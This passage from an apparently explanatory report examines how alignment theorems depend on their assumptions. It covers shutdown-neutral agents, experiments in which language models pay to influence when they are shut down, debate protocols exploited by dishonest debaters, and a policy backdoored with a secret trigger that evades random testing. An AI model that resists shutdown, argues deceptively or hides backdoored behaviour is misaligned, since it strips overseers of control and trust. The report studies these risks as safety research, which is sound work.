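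Thornley doesn't calculate how much error the proposal tolerates, but the parcel example allows a rough estimate. Suppose training only partly succeeds, so that the robot gives weight w to expected parcels and 1 − w to the neutral average, which is 15 if it leaves the switch alone and 14 if it disables it. The robot disables the switch only if w is above 12.5%. If disabling the switch loses the robot only a hundredth of a parcel, the threshold falls to 0.125%. As with utility indifference, the safety margin depends on what the agent loses by interfering, but Thornley's agent doesn't need precisely balanced payoffs.

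Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown will almost always have a downside for the agent, because it uses resources the agent could have put toward its goals. One exception is accidental resistance, such as building a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Another is when the agent would take surviving after resistance as evidence of its power, and so would expect to achieve more in that case. Thornley expects such an agent to put very few resources into resisting, and adds that people can make resistance require more resources.

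### What neutral agents do badly

Neutral agents can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. It earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step, which has a 99% chance of happening if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. Honest work therefore earns $100 on average, and theft earns only $3. But theft earns more whether the agent shuts down early ($2 against $1) or late ($102 against $101), so the neutral agent steals.

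Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: you will either go to jail or not, and either way you will be richer if you don't pay. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This remedy works for a theft of $2, but not for irreversible harm.

A version of the old problem in which an agent builds an arm to press its own button also arises here. Suppose an agent will earn an extra $3 after a good coin toss if it keeps running, but people will probably shut it down first. If it builds a machine beforehand to resist shutdown after a good toss, a late shutdown becomes better evidence that the toss was good. In Thornley's example, the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33, so a neutral agent builds the machine.

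Thornley points out that the agent has to commit to resisting before the toss, since resisting would no longer be worthwhile afterwards, and that such commitments use up resources. But the cost can't be trivial. In this example, it would have to exceed about 42 cents at each length, out of earnings of $2 to $3.33.

### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary reward favors whichever length pays best. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward that discourages an agent from repeating the same length. The agent plays a series of runs in identical environments without remembering its earlier choices. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

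λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is 0.9, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. With two lengths available, an agent that chose "long" in both of its first two runs gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing "long" again and 1.11 times for choosing "short". The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length by flipping a coin and then collect as much as it can.

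Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. They used 976 grids for training, 96 for tuning and 200 for testing, and no test grid was a rotation, reflection or shifted copy of a training grid. They measured two things:

- *Neutrality score*: the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.
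- *Usefulness score*: the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Agents with ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality on the test grids. Agents with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. (A 79–21 split would score about 0.75.) They also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

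The first results for language models, reported in April 2026, didn't hold up as well. They included a neutrality score of 0.96, but some of the results turned out to be partly driven by the order of the options. The October update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* randomized the order, used larger models and let them reason before answering. It reported neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88 for four models, and usefulness scores of at least 0.99.

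The update also tested whether the models would pay to influence shutdown, which they hadn't practiced in training. In one prompt, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work that would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work that would score 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. The table gives the share of answers that chose to influence shutdown:

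| Model | No extra training | Ordinary reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |

Training moved all four models in the right direction, but they still paid to influence shutdown in most of their answers. The effect of training doesn't seem to be just added randomness. When the gain from interfering was small, Qwen3-14B interfered in only 44.6% of answers, and noise alone would have moved that rate toward 50% but not below it.

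Thornley's proof covers agents that fully satisfy POST and several other conditions, but these models satisfy POST only partly. In the prompt above, an agent that gave even 20% of its weight to the neutral average would decline to write the script, so the models were probably still mostly maximizing expected score when they chose to interfere. Neutrality weakens when agents satisfy POST only approximately, at least in these models and on simple written choices.

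### Do language models have complete preferences already?

Without the new training, the four language models had neutrality scores between 0.03 and 0.23, so they almost always chose the same shutdown time when given the same prompt again. Thornley defines an agent as preferring whatever it reliably chooses, and by that definition the models had clear preferences about when to shut down. But in the published examples the late shutdown came with a better score, so the models may have chosen based only on the score.

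The models also had to pick one of the options, so this test shares the weakness of the earlier forced-choice studies. A better test for incompleteness is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option every time, whereas a model with a preferential gap may keep choosing at random. After the new training, models chose fairly randomly between early and late shutdown across prompts with different pairs of scores, which looks more like a gap than indifference. So training can apparently produce something close to incomplete preferences, even if models don't start with them.

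### What does a shutdown request tell the agent?

Thorstad thinks that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. In the basic version, the agent chooses what to do about the button before anybody has made that request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, whose preference depends on what he has said. It would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but it drops them when he tells it to.

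If the model includes a request to shut down, the agent may take the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if it goes well and −100 if it leads to disaster, while shutting down is worth 0. The agent will prefer to shut down if the request makes it think that disaster is more than about 9% likely. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike disobeying for its own sake, which violates Thornley's assumption that agents don't care whether they tried to manipulate the button.

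Thornley anticipates the second point and doubts that developers could train a reliable aversion to manipulating the button, because it is hard to specify what counts as manipulation. Thorstad answers that preventing a catastrophe takes much less than perfect obedience, and gives the example of a dog that often disobeys its owner but won't eat him.

How much the objection matters depends on what kind of agent training produces. Thornley's theorem still applies to an agent that still prefers to stay on after hearing the request. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that such agents are likely. But POST is meant as a backup in case training gives an agent the wrong goals, and an agent with the wrong goals may not care what the request implies about human interests.

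Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents less useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent collects 4, but a perfectly neutral one picks either length with equal probability and collects 3 on average. It still gets the maximum usefulness score. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Thorstad notes that this loss can grow without limit, although with two possible run lengths it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

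In deployment, the agent would face uncertain shutdown times, and Thornley's rule wouldn't require it to choose at random how long to run. But the agent wouldn't give up anything to stay on, even when its user would want it to. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from ordinary usefulness, which they leave for future experiments.

### Obedience that no reward can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for dropping the completeness assumption for human preferences too. Developers usually make raters choose between two answers even if the raters can't compare them. Such a rater may choose differently on different days. The AI will then infer that the rater is irrational and have less reason to defer. The paper concludes that the AI needs to be able to represent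 options as incomparable.

For shutdown, they propose giving up a different axiom, continuity. They prove a version of Thornley's result for cases where preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task are independent, so that total utility is the sum of the two. Their solution makes the value of shutting down depend on what the human has said, and ranks obedience above any amount of task performance. If obeying were worth 1,000 parcels, a robot that could deliver 1,001 by disobeying would disobey. With *lexicographic* preferences, no number of parcels outweighs obedience. Such preferences violate continuity because they are non-Archimedean, meaning that some values are infinitely larger than others.

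The proposal avoids having to set a precise weight, but under uncertainty it lets tiny differences in the probability of obedience decide between plans. Suppose one plan has a 99.9999% chance of obedience and delivers a thousand parcels, while another has a 99.99991% chance and delivers none. A strictly lexicographic robot chooses the second plan. Task performance matters only when two plans are exactly tied on obedience, which will rarely happen in a complicated environment. Designers could have the robot ignore small differences in probability, but they would have to decide how small, and many ignored risks could add up. Benavoli and colleagues also concede that instruction-dependent preferences are hard to learn from preference data.

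### Which results need completeness?

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes complete preferences as a condition common to the main shutdown theorems. This is too broad, because Thornley's result that agents act on their preferences about the button doesn't list completeness among its conditions, and Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem covers any decision procedure that is retargetable in the right way. The verdicts below are this report's own applications of the robustness test, except that Thornley proposed POST as a way around the second result and Benavoli and colleagues argued for the fifth verdict.

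| Conclusion | Verdict without completeness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that prefers to stay on will resist shutdown | Holds | The proof doesn't use completeness |
| A useful agent will usually have preferences about when it shuts down | Reverses for POST-agents | They rank runs of the same length but have no preferences between lengths |
| Indifference to the button conflicts with sensible betting | Holds | The proof needs only a circle of strict preferences |
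| Behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants | Holds | Allowing gaps only adds more possible explanations |
| A robot will defer to a rational human | Weakens | A rational human with gaps can look irrational when forced to choose |
| Most settings of a retargetable agent lead it to avoid shutdown | Holds | The condition concerns the decision procedure, not preferences |
| Almost any imperfect proxy reward is hackable | Untested | The definition of hacking assumes that the true reward ranks every policy |

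An ideal POST-agent that can choose its shutdown time with certainty is consistent with the power-seeking theorem, because it isn't retargetable in the way the theorem requires. It picks a trajectory length at random whatever the rewards are, so swapping the rewards can't make it favor staying on.

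## Do results that assume unlimited computation apply to real agents?

Some results that assume unlimited computation still hold when theorists limit the agent's computation, and others hold only under new assumptions. One famous ideal agent has serious problems even with unlimited computation. Running out of computing time may prevent an agent from finding its best option. This differs from having incomplete preferences, which may leave the agent with no best option.

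### AIXI and the choice of programming language

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is about as idealized as an agent can be, and no computer can run it, even in principle. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and weights each by a simplicity prior, which halves with each extra bit of program length. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

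The length of a program depends on the programming language, but this hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions. A translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another, so changing the language adds only a fixed amount to the limit on the agent's mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this guarantee does not extend to agents that act.

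Suppose the warehouse robot always goes by road. Leike and Hutter's method gives a language in which a very short program describes a strange world. In that world, everything is normal while the robot keeps to the road, but if it ever enters the tunnel, it never gets any reward again. If the robot gives this world a probability of 99%, and the most reward it could ever earn is 1, it expects at most 0.01 from entering the tunnel. It will therefore keep to the road as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It also never learns that it is wrong, because the strange world and the normal ones predict the same observations while it stays on the road, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 99%.

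Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and it can make AIXI keep following any computable policy, provided the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. An agent rewarded for guessing the next bit of a sequence could keep following a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable world, but a bad prior can prevent this. The hotel-booking assistant failed because its prior excluded the truth, but AIXI can fail even though its prior excludes no computable world.

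The negative result also holds for agents with limited computation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from taking any action. Leike and Hutter add that dogmatic priors can trap Bayesian agents in general, if the agents' hypotheses include worlds that react to their actions and the prior weights can be set freely. But these results show only that bad priors exist. Leike and Hutter call the languages that define their priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and the difference can look small. In the robot example, ordinary programs need only seven extra bits in the dogmatic language.

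There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward ignores threats about later ones, and in some worlds where no mistake is permanent, a sufficiently patient agent eventually does well. Deliberate exploration also helps. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best possible reward on average, whatever the language, but it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. That makes it a poor choice when people want a safe agent.

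### Debates with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to judge answers they couldn't work out themselves. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, each trying only to win, and a human judge picks the winner.

The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements.

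Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds a single number is left. The judge has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can do even less, and never has to inspect more than about log n bits of the debate for a question n bits long.

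Limited computation is a problem for the debaters. Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and for a 31-digit range that may take more computation than he has. Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, and acknowledged that any practical system could only approximate optimal play. They hoped nearly optimal debaters would still try to be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument".

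Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a specific way for it to go wrong in 2020, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Here is an illustration. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Her argument is that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and she divides each half in the same way. Bob can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, since there are tests that do this without finding a factor. But he can't find the factor, so he has to guess which half to challenge. After about a thousand guesses, he almost certainly arrives at some number that really doesn't divide Alice's, and the judge sides with her. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. (A judge could run the primality test too, but most hard questions have no such shortcut.)

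### Debates that an honest debater can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restored the guarantee for debaters with limited computation. Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of the debaters, which makes it harder for them to keep a false story consistent. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation.

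In exchange, the theorem covers fewer problems. It requires an argument of polynomial length that people could check step by step if they had the time, which rules out Alice's division of a 300-digit range. Both debaters must also accurately predict what people would say about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if those predictions are only roughly right, or if people are wrong about some steps.

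They do allow for judgments that vary from person to person, but then the final answer mustn't be too sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If changing the probability of each judgment by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, the number of human judgments grows with K². This condition is stricter than it seems. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and passes only if people approve every one. If they approve each step with probability 0.9999, the plan passes 90% of the time, but at 0.999 it passes only 37% of the time. K is therefore at least about 600, and the savings in human judgments disappear once K reaches roughly the square root of the number of steps, which is 32 here.

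A constant number of human judgments can also be large. With the numbers in the published protocol, a K of 1 requires about 20 million human judgments of the disputed step. The proof can probably be improved, and the computer-checked version uses different numbers, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful of ratings is enough.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flawed one. Alice then says which estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that part. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't reliably show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so the honest debater needs about as much computation as the dishonest one.

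The new assumption is that correct arguments are *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Without it, Bob could defeat a sound argument by doubting every step slightly. If an argument has a million necessary steps and he gives each a 99.9999% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, yet Alice can't correct any single estimate by more than one in a million. Arguments with many necessary steps are a problem for both this protocol and the earlier one with noisy judgments, and many safety arguments may have that form.

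*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols that need only one AI system instead of two. All these theorems concern what an honest debater *could* do, but they don't show that training would produce a debater that does it.

### Agents that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both will defect.

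That prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. One option is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies a more robust program, FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

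Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. The result follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If p had a proof, both would find it and cooperate, which would make p true. The system can prove this from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove p, and the FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

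Earlier versions of this result allowed proofs of any length, so no computer could run the agents. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is large enough, the required proof fits within the limit, because its length grows much more slowly than k. The proof has to include k, but writing a number takes only about as many symbols as it has digits. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, for instance, takes 333 binary digits to write down.

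Critch's theorem (journal version 2019) also covers pairs of agents with different code. Each agent must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search a little further when the other's program is longer. If their search limits are large enough, both cooperate. A FairBot still can't be exploited if its proof system is sound, because it never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate.

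The conclusion holds here almost unchanged, but the limit is on the length of proofs, not on time. A blind search through all 1,000-character texts in a 50-symbol alphabet would have to check about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of them. The theorem also requires actual proofs about the opponent, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a short proof about a language model with billions of parameters. Critch's result doesn't cover agents that have only statistical evidence about each other.

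### Learning about a world that is too complex to model

Limited agents also have a problem that faster reasoning wouldn't fix. AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. The paper studies learners whose hypotheses only partly describe the world.

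In each round, the learner picks an option, sees an outcome and gets a reward. A hypothesis restricts the average outcome that each option can have, and an adversary can choose anything within those restrictions. The learner's target is the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy had already shown that for a large class of such problems, a learner can keep its total shortfall from this target growing only about as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall to about a tenth. But that result didn't limit the learner's computation.

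Kosoy and Pathak prove that a polynomial-time learner can do equally well in one special case. The options and the outcomes each have to form a ball, and the hypotheses have to be linear constraints that don't come too close to merely grazing it. (They had a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.)

The guarantee is fragile, though. If the options form a cube instead of a ball, or the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), the learning problem becomes *NP-hard*. This means a fast learner would give a fast method for thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have none. One of these is Max-Cut, which is like dividing workers between two shifts so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. Kosoy and Pathak show how to turn any Max-Cut problem into a learning problem whose best option gives the best division.

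This rules out a learner that succeeds on *every* problem of the given kind, but it is little evidence about typical ones. An NP-hard problem needs only some hard cases, and it can be easy in almost every case people meet. For example, if the quarrels form a chain, the manager can just alternate the shifts. Even small random disturbances can make learning easier. Kosoy and Pathak mention work on *smoothed* adversaries, which can't aim at one exact outcome, where efficient learning is possible with the help of an optimization routine. That work measures success differently, so the verdict on whether typical robust bandits are easy is "untested".

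Some problems are hard in typical cases. Cryptography depends on them, because a code that was hard to break for only a few keys would be useless. But showing that a problem is typically hard takes an argument about how the cases arise, which an NP-hardness proof doesn't provide.

### Is it intractable to check that an AI is safe?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that it is computationally hard to check whether a policy is perfectly safe. The central proof takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Checking that is *coNP-complete*, so no fast method works for all formulas unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

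Yao extends this to policies that may sometimes fail, but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which means less than one failure among all 2ᵐ possible inputs. Yao thinks that society will demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and claims that this falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, and then there are at most 537 million inputs, few enough to test them all. The theorem doesn't apply to more complex systems at that tolerance.

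Another of Yao's theorems is supposed to extend impossibility results for perfect safety to any positive tolerance. It can't hold in general, since every policy meets a tolerance of 100%. In Yao's simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met a tolerance of 1%.

Random testing shows how much easier the tolerant version is. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, however large m is. That is a lot of testing, but not an intractable amount. The confidence figure holds only if the tests resemble real use and testers recognize failures.

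Yao answers the complaint about worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned system will look for the rare inputs on which it can do harm. This is a good reason to want safety on every input, which random testing can't establish. But the hardness proof also relies on a second worst case, in which the verifier must handle every possible policy, including ones built from the hardest formulas. Developers only have to check the system they have built, and they can try to build one that is easy to check.

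Real agents might fail to detect a misbehaving policy through testing if somebody is working against them. Yao describes a policy with a cryptographic backdoor, but it misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand. A much better example would be a policy that misbehaves only when it sees a secret 128-bit password. For nearly every choice of password, a billion billion random tests would almost certainly miss the misbehavior.

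Worst-case results are therefore the right ones to use when an adversary chooses the case, as when a dishonest debater picks the argument or a saboteur picks the backdoor. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce policies that are hard to check, although it might produce one if the system learned to hide its aims. To find out how often training produces such policies, researchers would have to study the policies themselves.

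## How should a paper report what its result depends on?

Krakovna and Kramar listed the assumption that no reward is negative, but didn't say that their conclusion about shutdown can reverse without it. Readers given only a list of assumptions have to work out for themselves which ones the conclusion depends on.

### What conferences ask authors to write

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. In the checklist, the organizers ask theorists to state every assumption behind each theorem. They also ask authors to point out strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice, and say how robust their results are when they do. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers on language processing, asks for much the same.

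Robustness analysis is meant to answer these questions, but authors face little pressure to answer them well. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should gain from being open about limitations. For theory papers, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. If most papers in alignment theory assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, that last standard could protect an assumption that badly needs testing.

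There is little evidence on whether checklists change what authors write. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 review the checklist answers for 234 papers whose authors volunteered. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers, and 35 described specific changes. Authors who used the tool twice tended to write much longer justifications the second time. But the study had no comparison group, and longer justifications aren't necessarily better. It also tested feedback on checklist answers rather than the checklist itself.

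### Fragile conclusions in economics

Economists have argued about this for much longer. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that researchers fitted many statistical models and reported the one they liked best. Leamer called a conclusion fragile if minor changes in assumptions could reverse it. The slogan "the mapping is the message" meant that researchers should report how their conclusions varied across a whole set of assumptions.

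Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder, using murder rates in 44 US states in 1950. A regression on all the available variables suggested that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to stay in the equation, and calculated the range of estimates that each could get by adjusting the others:

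| Researcher | Variables that must stay in | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

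A negative number means that executions increase murders. The first two researchers could each honestly report that they found a deterrent effect in every variation they tried. Only the full table shows that the conclusion depends on who chose the variations, and Leamer judged it too fragile to believe. A 1985 follow-up set a general standard that the set of assumptions must be wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful.

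According to *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, sensitivity analysis improved economists' practice but didn't revolutionize it. The essay gives more credit to better research designs, especially real and natural experiments. Alignment theorists should probably expect something similar from better reporting. It can show which assumption matters, but someone still has to train agents to find out whether that assumption holds.

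For models that inform policy, the European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment also recommend *sensitivity auditing*. An auditor checks the numbers and asks who framed the question, whether the modeller had a reason to make the result look more or less certain, and whether the model addresses the right problem. A company that proves its own AI system safe also chooses the definition of "safe". Changing the theorem's assumptions won't reveal whether the company chose a convenient definition, so it should have to defend the definition too.

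### An assumption table for one theorem

A paper could report what its result depends on in a table with a row for each assumption. The columns would give the assumption's role, where the proof uses it, the weakest known substitute, what happens to the result without it, and the evidence that real systems satisfy it.

A theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case. Suppose a doctor consults two AI models that know more about treatments than she does. Each belongs to a different drug company and values a prescription for that company's drug 0.2 more than the doctor does, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Neither model is aligned with the doctor, but their biases cancel, because averaging their utilities adds 0.1 to both drugs and so favors neither.

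Collina and colleagues call this *market alignment*. It requires some weighted average of the models' utilities, shifted by a constant, to be within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. Here ε is zero, but if the doctor could also recommend exercise, which neither company sells, the average would favor drugs over exercise by 0.1. The best shift would split that difference, so ε would be 0.05.

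By their Theorem 1, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided the developers are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its model alone. The proof uses the assumption that if one developer switched to the aligned model's way of talking to her, the outcome would be the same whichever developer it was. Since no developer gains by switching, the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise. That average tracks the user's utility to within ε both before and after the switch, so switching can't improve her utility by more than 2ε. The doctor therefore loses at most 0.1.

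The assumption table below applies the earlier typology of roles to the theorem of Collina and colleagues, who don't provide such a table. The substitute for equilibrium comes from rerunning their proof.

| Assumption | Role | Where the proof uses it | Weakest known substitute | Effect of dropping it | Evidence about real systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market alignment in every case | Substantive | Links the developers' gains to the user's | A match on average, in equilibrium and after a switch | Fails: models with a shared bias can all hide the same fact | Tests with prompted models, films and opinion polls |
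| Same outcome whichever developer switches | Tractability | Lets the proof add up the developers' gains | Outcomes that differ by at most δ | Untested | None, but true if any model could teach the user her best action |
| No developer can gain by switching | Substantive | Rules out a rise in the developers' average utility | Each could gain at most η, and the user loses at most 2ε + η | Fails: the models may reveal nothing | Only simulations of a simplified game |
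| The user knows how each model behaves and responds optimally | Galilean: sets aside human error | Ensures that she benefits from an aligned model | Honest reporting and noisy choice | Fails: she may ignore the one helpful model | None |

The entry with the most evidence also needs the most care. Collina and colleagues had a language model judge moral scenarios using 100 differently worded prompts, and used another prompt to simulate the human. The best weighted average of the resulting judgments had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single prompt's. For film ratings, where the target was real people's average scores, the reduction was about 71%. They also found that combining language models' opinions matched people's poll answers better than any single model did.

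These tests measured average error, whereas market alignment limits the largest error. The weaker substitute in the table limits only the average error, but across the situations that arise when developers compete, and the tests averaged over a set of films. Rewording a prompt is also a poor way to represent the conflicting interests of rival companies.

### Replacing an exact condition with a bound

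Collina and colleagues themselves relax the exact condition in the second row. In their Theorem 2, the outcomes can differ by up to δ depending on which developer switches, and the user then loses at most 2ε + δ. This relaxation requires her to report her beliefs honestly and choose with some noise, taking better options more often. Without the noise, a tiny difference in what she learned from two models could completely change her choice.

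They also give formulas for δ and for the loss from noisy choice, so readers can calculate how strong the guarantee is. Suppose the doctor has three treatments to choose from, ε is 0.05, and she uses the amount of noise that makes the guarantee strongest. If an aligned model could teach her the exact value of each treatment, she would lose at most 0.10 compared with a fully informed doctor. That limit rises to 0.24 if her estimates could be off by 0.001, and to 0.56, more than half the scale, if they could be off by 0.01.

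The formulas also show how long the conversation might have to be. Under a further condition on how the doctor's information overlaps with the models', the theorem guarantees that, with 99% probability, an honest conversation will bring her estimates within 0.01 after about 900 billion billion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a conversation of ordinary length. A reader can discover this only because the bound is explicit.

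Collina and colleagues' Theorem 6 avoids the doubtful condition by having the user evaluate every model first and then consult only the best one. She would choose any developer that switched to an aligned model, and the outcome would be the same whichever developer it was, so the limit returns to 2ε. She has to evaluate the models accurately, but here too the proof still works if she makes mistakes. If she misjudges each model's value by at most η, she loses at most the larger of 2ε and 2η, though the paper doesn't state this bound. This version is probably the most useful one for a developer or a hospital, because people can measure how well they evaluate models.

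### What proof checkers add

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, explains that Lean checks a proof of the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. Of 290 results with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary.

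A missing hypothesis can be hard to spot. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because a, b and c can all be zero. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. Contradictory assumptions are more worrying for alignment, because every conclusion follows from them. If a theorist accidentally makes two assumptions that can't both be true, Lean will accept a proof that the robot is safe.

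Proof checkers are most useful for the middle columns of the table. Lean can flag a hypothesis that a proof never uses, and the author can delete it to get a more general theorem. The author can also weaken a hypothesis, run the check again and see which steps fail. These checks show only what a particular proof needs. For example, the original power-seeking proofs used optimality, but a similar conclusion holds without it.

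Trying such variants is becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. The startup Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing an enormous classification theorem in algebra. Most alignment proofs are far smaller. Once a proof is in Lean, AI systems could try dozens of weaker hypotheses and search for a new proof or a counterexample each time. This might settle many of the verdicts still marked "untested".

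People still have to read the definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of them, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the hardest ones. An alignment theorem has fewer, but they include terms such as "shutdown" and "harm", and no computer can confirm that the formal version matches what people care about. Lean also cannot fill in the last column. It could verify every step of Collina and colleagues' proof, but that would not be evidence that the biases of real AI companies cancel out.

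### Objections to requiring a table
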